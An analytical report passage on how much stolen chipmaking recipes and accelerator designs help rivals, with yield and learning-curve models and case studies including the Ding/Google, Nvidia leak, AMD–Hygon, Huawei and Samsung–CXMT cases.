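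The designer can also split the accelerator into smaller linked chips, called chiplets. If it is split into four chiplets of 2 cm², each chiplet has a yield of 37% at 0.5 defects per cm² and 82% at 0.1. The gain comes from testing the chiplets before joining them, so that a defect wastes 2 cm² of silicon instead of 8. If the company joined untested chiplets at the higher defect density, all four would work only 2% of the time, the same as the single large chip.

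Joining chiplets also causes losses. If a package needs four bonds and each succeeds 95% of the time, only 81% of packages survive, and each failure can waste chiplets that had already passed their tests. For this reason, *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), another cost model, does not just multiply the yields of the separate stages for multi-chip systems. A company that relies on chiplets needs less help with defects but more with packaging.

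| Chip | Yield at D = 0.5 | Yield at D = 0.1 | Increase in working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 61% | 90% | 1.5 times |
| Accelerator, 8 cm², random defects | 2% | 45% | 25 times |
| Accelerator, 8 cm², clustered defects (α = 2) | 11% | 51% | 4.6 times |
| Accelerator, 8 cm², needs 14 of 16 cores, random defects | 28% | 96% | 3.4 times |
| Accelerator as four 2 cm² chiplets, before assembly, random defects | 37% | 82% | 2.2 times |

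A company can partly make up for a lack of manufacturing know-how by designing chips that still work with some defects. A stolen process is therefore worth most to a company that needs large chips and cannot design around their defects.

### How losses compound across steps

Every manufacturing step can ruin some chips, and the survival rates multiply. If a process has 615 steps and 99.9% of the chips survive each one, 54% survive to the end. At 99.99% per step, 94% would survive, and at 99%, 0.2% would.

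A nearly complete recipe can therefore be much worse than a complete one. Suppose the stolen files cover 605 of the 615 steps, and the company develops its own versions of the other ten, each of which leaves only 95% of the chips undamaged. The yield drops from 54% to 33%. If one of those ten steps ruins every wafer, the company has no chips to sell.

Yield also falls as chips get larger. If random defects in one process step ruin 0.1% of 1 cm² chips, they ruin 0.8% of 8 cm² chips. After 615 such steps, fewer than 1% of the larger chips still work.

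We can estimate what a single stolen trick is worth in the same way. Suppose a cleaning procedure removes 0.05 defects per square centimetre. Under the simple formula, it multiplies the yield of an 8 cm² accelerator by 1.49 in any factory. A 2% yield rises to 3%, while a 45% yield rises to 67%, so a factory that has already solved most of its other problems gets far more extra chips from the same secret.

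Many losses have causes other than stray particles. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and a colleague surveyed factories run by five chip companies and separated random losses from systematic ones. Systematic losses follow a pattern, such as chips failing all around the edge of the wafer or a whole film lifting off. They exceeded random losses in eight of the eleven products for which Leachman gives figures. Engineers can often trace a pattern to its cause and fix it fairly quickly, whereas reducing random losses takes a fundamentally cleaner process and cleaner equipment. Stolen troubleshooting records would probably help more with systematic losses than with those caused by dirty machines.

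### What chipmakers learn from experience

Yields usually start low and rise as a factory gains experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which often plots the cost of a chip against the total number made so far. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated these curves for seven generations of DRAM, using quarterly data on 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from market prices and each company's share of sales. On average, costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a roughly thousandfold increase in cumulative output would cut the cost of a chip to 11% of its original level.

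Irwin and Klenow also estimated that an extra chip made by another company lowered a firm's costs about 30% as much as an extra chip of its own, whether or not the other company was in the same country. The rest of the industry had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so in total a firm learned at least as much from others' production as from its own. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge had spread. They mention joint ventures and engineers changing jobs or swapping information, but some of the knowledge may have been stolen.

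These estimates imply a rough ceiling on what theft could add. If a theft were so complete that the thief learned as much from the chips other companies made as from its own, its effective experience would grow by a factor of 3.3 at most, or about 1.7 doublings, and its costs would fall by no more than about 32%. That is a big advantage in a market as competitive as DRAM, but it would not turn a weak producer into a leader. The ceiling applies only to companies like those in the data, which were already selling the chip. A company that could not make the chip at all might gain much more.

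The 20% figure is uncertain because experience and time increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average learning rate was still 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit generation fell from 18% to about 1%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, estimated less learning once it accounted for companies making several products at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life, which suggests that stolen know-how is worth more before production starts than two years into it.

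Experience with one generation did not always help with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful effect in only two of the seven cases they tested, and seven companies successfully entered the DRAM market at the 64-kilobit generation without having produced DRAM before. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that companies were more likely to adopt a new manufacturing process if they had experience with the generation just before it, but found no evidence that experience with older generations helped. If stolen knowledge ages in the same way, a recipe two generations old is of little use in reaching the frontier.

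Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved because engineers deliberately worked on them, not simply because companies made more chips. They also found that some of what a company learns while developing a process applies only to the site where it did the work, so the company loses that knowledge when it moves the process to a factory. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when they had a separate development facility, when it was close to the factory, and when both used the same equipment, but a thief has no access to the victim's development facility.

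A new process also took engineers away from existing ones, which then improved more slowly. A company that puts its best people on a stolen process may therefore get lower yields on the chips it already sells.

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, report that factories that began with very high defect densities had difficulty catching up with those that began with low ones, especially on the most advanced processes. This suggests that stealing a process would be valuable even if it only gave the rival a better starting point.

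They also compared the costs of poor yields and lateness for eight processes used to make 4-megabit DRAM. In the first month of production, being late cost each producer $93 to $112 a chip, measured against the price the earliest sellers had received. Poor yields mostly cost less than $14 a chip, although one process with extremely low yields lost over $1,400 a chip at its worst. For a commercial memory maker, the months a theft saves may therefore be worth more than the wafers. A government that wants accelerators for its own use has less reason to care about falling prices, but it still needs enough working chips.

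### A model of the months saved

To turn a better start into months, suppose that the defect density falls by a constant percentage each month:

D(t) = D₀ × exp(−t / τ)

Here D₀ is the defect density when production starts, t is the number of months since then, and τ (tau) is the learning time, the number of months it takes for defects to fall by 63%. A short learning time means fast learning. The time needed to reach a target density D* is

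t = τ × ln(D₀ / D*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a stolen recipe halves the starting level, it saves τ × ln 2, or about 0.69 × τ. With a learning time of 12 months, that is 8.3 months, whatever the target. With a learning time of 24 months it is 16.6 months, so a slow learner gains more time from the same head start.

Suppose two companies both need to reach 0.1 defects per square centimetre. One has stolen a recipe and starts at 0.5, with a learning time of 24 months. The other is honest and starts at 1.0, with a learning time of 12 months. The thief takes 38.6 months to reach the target, and the honest company takes 27.6. The thief has fewer defects for the first 16.6 months. By then both are at 0.25, where an 8 cm² accelerator yields about 14%. The honest company is ahead from then on, so judging the two by their first chips would give the wrong idea of which will reach the target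 first.

The theft still saved the thief 16.6 months, even though a better-run company beat it. Without the recipe, the thief would have started at 1.0 and, learning at the same slow pace, would have needed 55.3 months. The inputs in the table are illustrative and do not describe any actual company.

| Case | Starting defect density | Learning time (τ) | Months to reach 0.1 | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
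| Slow learner, no theft | 1.0 | 24 months | 55.3 | – |
| Theft improves the start | 0.5 | 24 months | 38.6 | 16.6 |
| Theft speeds up learning | 1.0 | 18 months | 41.4 | 13.8 |
| Theft does both | 0.5 | 18 months | 29.0 | 26.3 |
| Honest fast learner | 1.0 | 12 months | 27.6 | – |

A head start and faster learning together save less time than the sum of what each would save alone, because a company that learns faster has less waiting time for a head start to remove.

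The difference in output can be larger than the difference in months suggests. After two years of production, about 5% of the slow learner's 8 cm² accelerator chips work without the recipe, compared with about 23% with it. For 1 cm² phone chips, the figures would be 69% and 83%.

Learning times of 12 to 24 months are plausible, though the best evidence is old. In Leachman's survey of three generations of manufacturing technology from about 1995 to 2002, the average rates of improvement correspond to learning times of 15 to 24 months. Individual products ranged from about 8 to 67 months. These figures are based on the share of chips lost, which falls at about the same rate as defect density only when losses are small. Factories in 2026 have better inspection tools and AI to help interpret the results, so they may learn faster, in which case a given head start saves fewer months.

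The model also assumes that defects can keep falling forever. The companies in the survey seemed unable to get losses on a 0.5 cm² chip below about 10%, even with mature processes. If a company's machines cannot do better than 0.15 defects per square centimetre, a stolen recipe will not get it to 0.1.

The model also excludes the time before production starts. A stolen recipe may let production start earlier, and the months gained would add to the savings in the table. If the company has to spend a year rebuilding the recipe for different machines, it may lose some of what it gained.

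### Better starts and faster learning

A stolen recipe mainly improves the yield a company starts with. How fast yield rises after that depends more on how well the company's engineers run experiments and find the causes of faults.

*Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) shows why two factories can learn at different speeds from the same recipe. To test a change, engineers usually split a batch of about 25 wafers, treat half of them the new way at one step, and compare the yields at the end. But yields also vary from wafer to wafer for other reasons, which can hide a real improvement. Bohn simulated thousands of these tests using wafer-by-wafer records from five plants. At four of the five, engineers would have missed a real 3% improvement more than a fifth of the time.

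Two of the plants made the same product with the same process. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement, one would have needed about 50 batches and the other, a year and a half into production, about 148. The true gap may have been wider, because the engineer who supplied the second plant's data had picked batches in which most wafers survived. Two years later the second plant needed only about 41, so a factory can become steadier, but having the right process had not made this one steady at the start.

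Some documents could also speed up learning. One company that Appleyard and colleagues studied, and identified only by a pseudonym, compiled a large binder for each new process before sending it to another factory. The binder contained the full specifications and a section on failure patterns to help engineers find the causes of faults. A thief with that section could skip many diagnostic experiments if its own machines failed in similar ways.

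Hiring the victim's engineers could give a company a better starting point and help it learn faster. But Appleyard and colleagues concluded that hiring a rival's engineers is not enough to reproduce its process, because much of the skill lies in how the whole organisation works together.

A stolen recipe can also slow learning if engineers copy settings they do not understand and then hesitate to change them. For example, a company working without the recipe might start with a defect level of 1.0 and a learning time of 12 months. If the recipe halves its starting defects but raises its learning time above about 17 months, the company will reach 0.1 later than it would have without the recipe.

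## Stolen designs for AI chips

Most companies that design AI accelerators pay a foundry to make them, so they could use a rival's chip design but not a stolen process recipe. A design exists as digital files at every stage, which makes it easier to copy than manufacturing skill. How much a stolen design helps depends on which files the thief gets and which factory will make the chip.

### What the files contain

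Architecture documents describe a chip's main parts, how much memory each has, which number formats each handles and how data move between them. They often record why the designers rejected other options. A rival with these documents can avoid some dead ends but still has to write all the circuit code.

Engineers describe a chip in code, written in a language such as Verilog, that specifies what each part does at every tick of the clock. A thief who has this code can simulate the chip straight away, though the code may have gaps where the owner licensed a block from another company, such as the interface to high-bandwidth memory. The thief's engineers also have to understand the code well enough to repair it, because any change can introduce faults. Testing for such faults takes up much of a chip project and often misses some. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only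 14% of chip projects produced a working chip the first time the factory made it. The owner's test suites may therefore save a thief as much work as the circuit code does.

The layout is the part of a design closest to a finished chip, since a foundry can make its printing masks from it, but it is also the hardest part to use at any foundry other than the one it was made for.

### Why a layout suits only one factory

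Designers need a process design kit from the foundry before they can begin a chip's layout. The kit contains rules, such as how close together two wires may run, and models of how fast the transistors switch. Designers then build most of the chip from a library of small ready-made circuits drawn to those rules. Another foundry's transistors have different sizes and speeds, so its library does not fit a layout made for the first foundry, and signals that used to arrive on time may arrive too late.

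In 2015, Apple ordered the same phone processor, the A9, from both Samsung and TSMC. The two foundries' processes were of the same generation, but Apple still needed a separate layout for each. Samsung's version measured 96 mm² and TSMC's 104.5 mm².

Moving a design to an older process is harder, even for a company that owns the design and both processes. In 2021 Intel released a desktop processor with a core it had designed for its 10 nm process and rebuilt for 14 nm. The core took up so much more space that the top model had eight cores, down from ten in its predecessor.

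A stolen design for one of the largest accelerators may be too big to make as a single chip on an older process. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 8.1 cm² of silicon and is made on a TSMC process of the 5 nm family. Its predecessor, the A100, is made at 7 nm and has 54.2 billion transistors on 8.3 cm². At the A100's density, the H100 would need about 12.2 cm², well over the lithography limit of 8.58 cm² for a single chip. A company limited to 7 nm would have to remove a third of the chip or split it in two, and either would mean redesigning much of it.

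Circuit code moves between factories more easily than a layout does, because software can translate most of it into the new foundry's library. But engineers have to redesign the analogue circuits for each process. These circuits handle continuously varying voltages and include the fast links to memory and other chips. The thief could avoid all this work by sending the stolen layout to the foundry it was drawn for, but that foundry already makes the original and could recognise the copy.

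### Software and the links between chips

The thousands of accelerators that train a large AI model constantly exchange results. Suppose each training step takes 100 milliseconds of calculation and 100 milliseconds of waiting for data from other chips. Doubling the speed of the chips would cut the step from 200 milliseconds to 150, and so would halving the wait. In this case, the network and the software that schedules it matter as much as the circuits.

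The software also has to handle breakdowns. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Without software that detects a failure and restarts the work quickly, a cluster that size would be idle much of the time.

A stolen compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into instructions for a chip, works only for chips that use the same instructions as the victim's. A rival could copy those instructions too, but would then have to follow the victim's later changes. Stealing Nvidia's code also would not give a rival the outside developers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips since the company released its CUDA software in 2007.

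### The Google files

The best-documented theft of accelerator designs mostly involved this kind of system knowledge. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he pasted text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

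The files described the architecture and functions of Google's TPU chips and systems, its GPU systems and a custom network card. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate and the software that coordinates thousands of them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. That summary does not mention a layout ready for manufacture. Meanwhile, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

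Witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether he could have done so. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years. His lawyers replied that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents and that patents had already disclosed some of the contents. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a defence expert said the files would not let anyone replicate Google's technology and had minimal value to competitors.

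Both sides' experts may have been partly right. Someone with Ding's files could have skipped much of the design work but would still have been far from having a supercomputer. They would have had to write the circuit code for the chips, find a foundry and hire a large team, or else buy another company's accelerators and adapt the software to them.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the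 Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

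No chip or supercomputer is known to have been built from the files. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. It accused them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The accusation does not establish that any of them made a product with Google's technology. The police arrested Ding in March 2024, about three months after he downloaded the files to his own computer, so the case can't show what a well-funded company would have done with them in five years.

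### The Nvidia leak

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had stolen employee passwords and some proprietary information. The group demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and publish the source code of its drivers, the software that connects a graphics card to the operating system. It then released some of the data, including source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game images, and threatened to release a folder of hardware files.

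The Nvidia leak is a rough natural experiment because it has a known date and gave many companies access to the same files at once. If the files had been enough to build a competitive accelerator, rival chips based on them should have appeared by about 2025. Almost five years after the leak, nobody seems to have publicly traced a rival chip to it. Within days of the leak, researchers did find that criminals were signing malware with Nvidia's stolen digital certificates so that Windows would trust it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $10.6 billion in the financial year that ended just before the break-in to $115 billion three years later, although the AI boom would probably have outweighed any damage from the leak.

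The lack of visible copies after the Nvidia leak is limited evidence that stolen designs don't help rivals. Only part of Nvidia's files was published, and most of that seems to have been software, not circuit code or layouts. Large Western companies had good reason to keep their engineers away from it, since Nvidia could have sued them. Chinese companies had less to fear from American courts, but in October 2022 the United States restricted their access to foreign foundries for powerful AI chips. A company could also have learned something from Nvidia's code without leaving traces in its own chips. A complete design might have been far more useful to a company with a good foundry.

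### AMD and Hygon

That combination occurred once, with the owner's consent. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD agreed to license its server processor technology to a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. They set up two joint ventures, with AMD holding 51% of the one that received the technology and 30% of the other, now known as Hygon, which designed and sold the chips. The licence covered Zen, the processor core that AMD was about to launch, and let the partners legally make chips that ran software for Intel and AMD processors.

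Hygon's first chip, Dhyana, went into production in July 2018, about 27 months after AMD announced the deal and a year after AMD's own version went on sale. It was nearly identical to AMD's chip, with Chinese encryption methods added. Hygon had AMD's help, a manufacturing process similar to the original and no need for new software, but it still took more than two years to turn a nearly finished design into a product.

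In June 2019 the United States put Hygon and its partners on a trade blacklist, and AMD said it had licensed only one generation and would not provide another. Hygon has since released several more generations, which it describes as its own work, including a processor with 64 cores, twice as many as Dhyana. Its revenue reached about 9.2 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2024. AMD launched a 192-core server processor that year, based on its fifth generation of Zen, so Hygon had advanced but had not closed the gap.

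Hygon's later chips suggest that a company can learn enough from one good design to keep developing it. But Hygon's engineers had years of lawful access to the design, and the company could sell chips and reinvest the money. A thief would have the files but no support in using them, and might have to hide where they came from. Hygon also sells AI accelerators, which is a harder business because customers can't simply run their existing software for Intel and AMD processors.

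### What the Huawei verdict covered

On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, on 10 of 12 counts. None of the counts concerned AI chips, so the verdict does not prove that stolen technology helped to create Ascend.

Huawei's convictions include conspiracy to steal trade secrets, wire and bank fraud, conspiracy to violate sanctions on Iran, and conspiracy to launder money (Pulliam and Parsons, 2026, *The Huawei Verdict*). The jury also convicted three subsidiaries of conspiring to steal trade secrets and commit wire fraud. It acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei's lawyer said the company would appeal (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The court has set sentencing for 14 September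 2027.

The technology in the case came mostly from telecommunications. Prosecutors told the jury about source code from Cisco's internet routers, part of a T-Mobile robot for testing phones, and a competitor's networking device that someone working for Huawei photographed at a trade show. The antenna company Quintel was another victim. The closest link to chips was CNEX, a Californian semiconductor start-up. According to Pulliam and Parsons, jurors heard that Huawei had hired a professor to gain access to a CNEX circuit board. Butash (2020) notes in *What's in the New Huawei Indictment?* that the 2020 indictment called the technology "memory hardware". CNEX made controllers for solid-state storage drives, which do not run AI models.

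Huawei and the prosecution disagreed about how much theft had contributed to the company's growth. An official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) said Huawei had built a global empire "on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception". Huawei's lawyer told the jury that the company "didn't steal its way to success", citing billions of dollars in licence fees and arguing that much of the material was already public. The verdict does not settle the disagreement, because a conspiracy conviction requires only an agreement to steal and a step towards doing so.

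### How fast a stolen design ages

Stolen designs lose value as the owner releases better ones. Nvidia launched its Hopper generation in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, with improved versions in between. Its A100, from 2020, could perform 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. The B200, a 2024 Blackwell package with two large chips, could perform about 2,250 trillion, which is an increase of about 64% a year. At that pace, a stolen design's performance relative to the newest chip halves about every 17 months.

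Suppose a thief needs 30 months to turn a stolen design into a product, slightly longer than Hygon needed with AMD's help. The table assumes that the copy performs as well as the original, which would require an equally good manufacturing process, and that the leader keeps improving at the same rate.

| Time of the theft | Copy appears after the original's launch by | Copy's performance relative to the newest chip |
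|---|---|---|
| 18 months before launch | 12 months | 61% |
| At launch | 30 months | 29% |
| Two years after launch | 54 months | 11% |

Designs are therefore worth much more before launch. According to the original 2024 indictment, Ding's files included software designs for the fourth and sixth generations of Google's TPU. Google announced the sixth in May 2024, more than a year after Ding finished copying. The fourth was already running in Google's data centres when he started copying, and by the end of 2025 Google was selling its seventh.

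But a rival may compare a stolen design with what it could design on its own, rather than with the newest chip. If its best effort would reach 20% of the leader's performance, a copy that reaches 29% is still 45% faster. A company limited to 7 nm by export controls can't make the latest designs at full size, so a good 7 nm design could stay useful to it for years. Some other files, such as test methods and software for recovering from failures, also lose value slowly because designers reuse them across chip generations.

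### Designing with AI

AI is making it quicker to design a chip without stealing anything. In early 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout for a small processor in 12 hours, without human help. A team of specialists would normally take months to complete all the stages involved. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, and Verkor compared its performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from about 2011. However, the processor is tiny compared with an AI accelerator, and the agent used a process design kit that academics had created for research, so no foundry could make the layout as it stands.

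The leaders benefit from AI too. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve code, found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. In 2025, Google said it was including the change in a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also made a key piece of software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. If AI lets the leaders release better chips sooner, stolen designs will become outdated faster than the table suggests.

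AI can also make a stolen design easier to use by explaining unfamiliar circuit code, writing missing tests and helping move the design to another foundry's library. If AI cut the conversion time in the table from 30 months to 15, a copy of a design stolen at launch would have 54% of the newest chip's performance instead of 29%.

Suppose a company needs 48 months to design and launch its own accelerator, or 30 months with a stolen design. The theft saves 18 months. If AI halves both times, the theft saves only nine months. Stolen designs would then be less valuable overall, even though AI had made them easier to use. The saving would disappear only if AI sped up original design much more than it sped up copying.

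Some stolen material will probably lose more value than the rest. Circuit code for standard parts is becoming easy to write, and AI models are good at translating software from one kind of accelerator to another. Records of how a chip behaved in use are harder to replace. They show which faults appeared only after manufacture, how often links failed in a cluster of thousands of chips, and which workloads ran slower than simulations had predicted. The owner learned these things by building and running the chips, and a rival without the records has to do the same.

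## Stolen process recipes and the rise of the memory maker CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei, China, in 2016, makes DRAM. In the second quarter of 2026, its share of global DRAM revenue reached 10% for the first time, behind only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까* (박, 2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint for that figure. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT reached that position using a manufacturing recipe stolen from Samsung. Their cases have produced an unusually detailed public record of a stolen chipmaking process, with dates for the plan, the theft, the equipment order and the first volume production.

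### Project Hefei

Samsung was the first company to mass-produce 18 nm DRAM. It began in February 2016, after five years of research and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) of spending, according to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025). CXMT opened a few months later with 2.6 trillion won from a local government, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*.

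In August 2016, the first two former Samsung employees to join CXMT presented its executives with Project Hefei, an investment plan for 18 nm DRAM. One of them, Jeon, later became the main witness about the plan. (The Korean press identifies most people in these cases by surname only.) Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung and had estimated the cost of factory equipment there.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* gives the plan's target dates, which the Korean outlet NoCut News took from leaked court documents. According to the prosecution, CXMT planned to have Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish research and development in July 2017, and be making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

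CXMT was only a few months old when it expected to have a process recipe within weeks. That timing is harder to explain innocently than a plan to have one eventually, which any new memory maker would have. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, Jeon testified in August 2026 that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had intended from the beginning to take Samsung's recipe, and that the company had no research facilities when it started.

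### From 536 steps to 615

CXMT's engineers first tried to rebuild the 18 nm process from memory. The Korean development team had ten members at that stage, and one of them, Jeon, says he had never worked on anything newer than a 40 nm process. Their recipe had 536 steps, and Jeon told the court it was poor, according to *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which retells reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

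A Samsung engineer named Park then joined CXMT. He had worked on process architecture, which means fitting the steps together, for Samsung's 18 nm DRAM. Investigators found that in September 2016, before leaving Samsung, he had copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook. He believed copying files or taking photographs would be too easy to detect, according to Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, and prosecutors later identified him by his handwriting. After he arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed after that.

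Accounts differ in some details. The ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026), in *항상 주변에 삼성·국정원이 있는지 확인하라*, also links the jump from 536 steps to 615 to a new recruit, but calls him a specialist in ion implanters, the machines that fire charged atoms into silicon. The recruit may be Park or someone else. Other reports put the recipe at 600 or 620 steps, which may be rounded figures or refer to Samsung's own version.

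The 79 extra steps make up 13% of the final recipe. Some may be trivial, since engineers can list one operation as a single step or as several. But a recipe that lacked even a few essential steps might not have produced working memory.

The notebook was probably closer to a detailed outline than to a full recipe. It covered 615 steps in twelve pages, or about 51 steps a page, which leaves roughly one line for each. A line has room for the name of the step, the machine and perhaps two or three settings, but a single plasma step can have ten. Park and his colleagues would have had to fill in the remaining settings from experience, from other documents or by running wafers.

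Park brought his notebook and his experience to CXMT at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the notes themselves contributed to the improvement after his arrival. He might still have spotted many of the missing steps without the notebook, and the team might have struggled to make sense of its one-line entries without him.

Diep Anh reports that prosecutors also compared CXMT's material with Samsung's and found a 98.2% match. If that figure counts steps, only about 11 of the 615 differed. But all 18 nm DRAM recipes have much in common, because every maker must clean, coat, print and etch the wafer in broadly the same order. Comparing two independently developed recipes, such as Samsung's and Micron's, would help show how much similarity to expect without copying.

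### The equipment order of 2018

In 2018 CXMT placed what Jeon called a "one-pass" order, spending 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) to buy all the machines for a production line's target capacity at once. A more cautious company would first equip a pilot line, learn which machines suited its process, and then order the rest. A one-pass order can save many months because the machines are built and installed while engineers are still improving the process. But if the recipe turns out to be wrong, many of the machines may be unsuitable.

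Jeon said that no company would take this risk without a recipe sure to work, and that the order had left him "100%" certain that CXMT was using Samsung's. He was well placed to judge, since his job was planning equipment purchases. But he inferred this from a spending decision, and he has said he knows nothing about the 18 nm process itself. He was also less definite three weeks later, on 1 October 2026, when prosecutors asked whether the sudden growth of the recipe had made him think that Samsung's technology had leaked. He replied that he had only suspected it.

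CXMT could have had other reasons to buy early. A local government was paying much of the cost and may have cared more about speed than about waste. American export controls were also a growing threat, and in October 2018 they cut off Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM start-up. If CXMT placed its order after that, it may have wanted the machines in Hefei before it was cut off too. The size of the order is therefore weaker evidence of a stolen recipe than Jeon suggested, although it shows that CXMT's managers were confident in whatever recipe they had.

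### Why there are two starting dates

CXMT was selling memory years before 2023, when prosecutors say it first mass-produced 18 nm DRAM. It announced volume production of its first chip, an 8-gigabit DDR4 memory, at a trade event in Hefei in 2019, according to 김 (2026) in *“메모리 1군 진입” 자신감… 5세대 D램 양산 공식화한 CXMT*.

The two dates refer to different processes. CXMT described its 2019 process as 19 nm, which made it sound almost the same as Samsung's. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights took the chip apart and measured its features at 22 nm, between two of Samsung's older generations (*CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm (22 nm) 8 Gb DDR4 Process Flow Full*). TechInsights classes the 18 nm process as CXMT's third generation, Li reported in the trade publication DIGITIMES. CXMT therefore had a product on sale about three years after starting up, but needed about seven to mass-produce the kind of DRAM that Project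 Hefei had promised.

| Milestone | Target in Project Hefei | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the recipe | September 2016 | September 2016, when Park copied his notes, according to prosecutors |
| Hire key Samsung engineers | October 2016 | Hiring began in August 2016 and went on for years |
| Finish research and development | July 2017 | CXMT was still modifying the process after 2017, according to prosecutors |
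| Make 10,000 wafers a month | August 2018 | Volume production of a 22 nm chip in 2019 and of 18 nm chips in 2023 |

CXMT obtained the recipe on schedule but reached 18 nm production about five years later than planned. Mass production came six to seven years after Park's notes, whereas Samsung had developed the process from scratch in five. Samsung had factories, experienced staff and an earlier generation of DRAM to build on, and CXMT had to acquire all of these. The recipe could not have made up for them, so unsurprisingly, copying the process took longer than developing it. The Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb also took longer than the original.

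It is unclear whether CXMT used Samsung's recipe to make its 2019 chip. Jeon's account suggests that it did, because by then CXMT had completed the 615 steps and ordered machines to run them. If so, its engineers may have found that they could not yet make 18 nm features reliably and started with larger ones, which are easier to print and etch. Alternatively, CXMT may have based its first product on technology it had obtained from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and worked on the 18 nm process separately. If CXMT did use Samsung's recipe for the 2019 chip, the theft also helped it start selling memory that year.

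### Adapting the recipe to the factory in Hefei

Prosecutors say CXMT's staff repeatedly modified and tested the process to suit Chinese facilities. This is consistent with Jeon's statement that the order of the steps stayed almost the same, because engineers can keep the order and still change hundreds of temperatures, gas flows and etching times.

The cases against other people suggest that Park's notes left gaps. Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'* reports that prosecutors found Kim, a former Samsung department head, had leaked documents on deposition (the laying down of thin films) and technical data on seven critical processes. Kim and an accomplice also gave CXMT a chipmaking equipment supplier's design data. The files on the seven processes could have supplied settings that did not fit in a one-line entry, and the supplier's data could have helped CXMT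 understand or adapt its machines.

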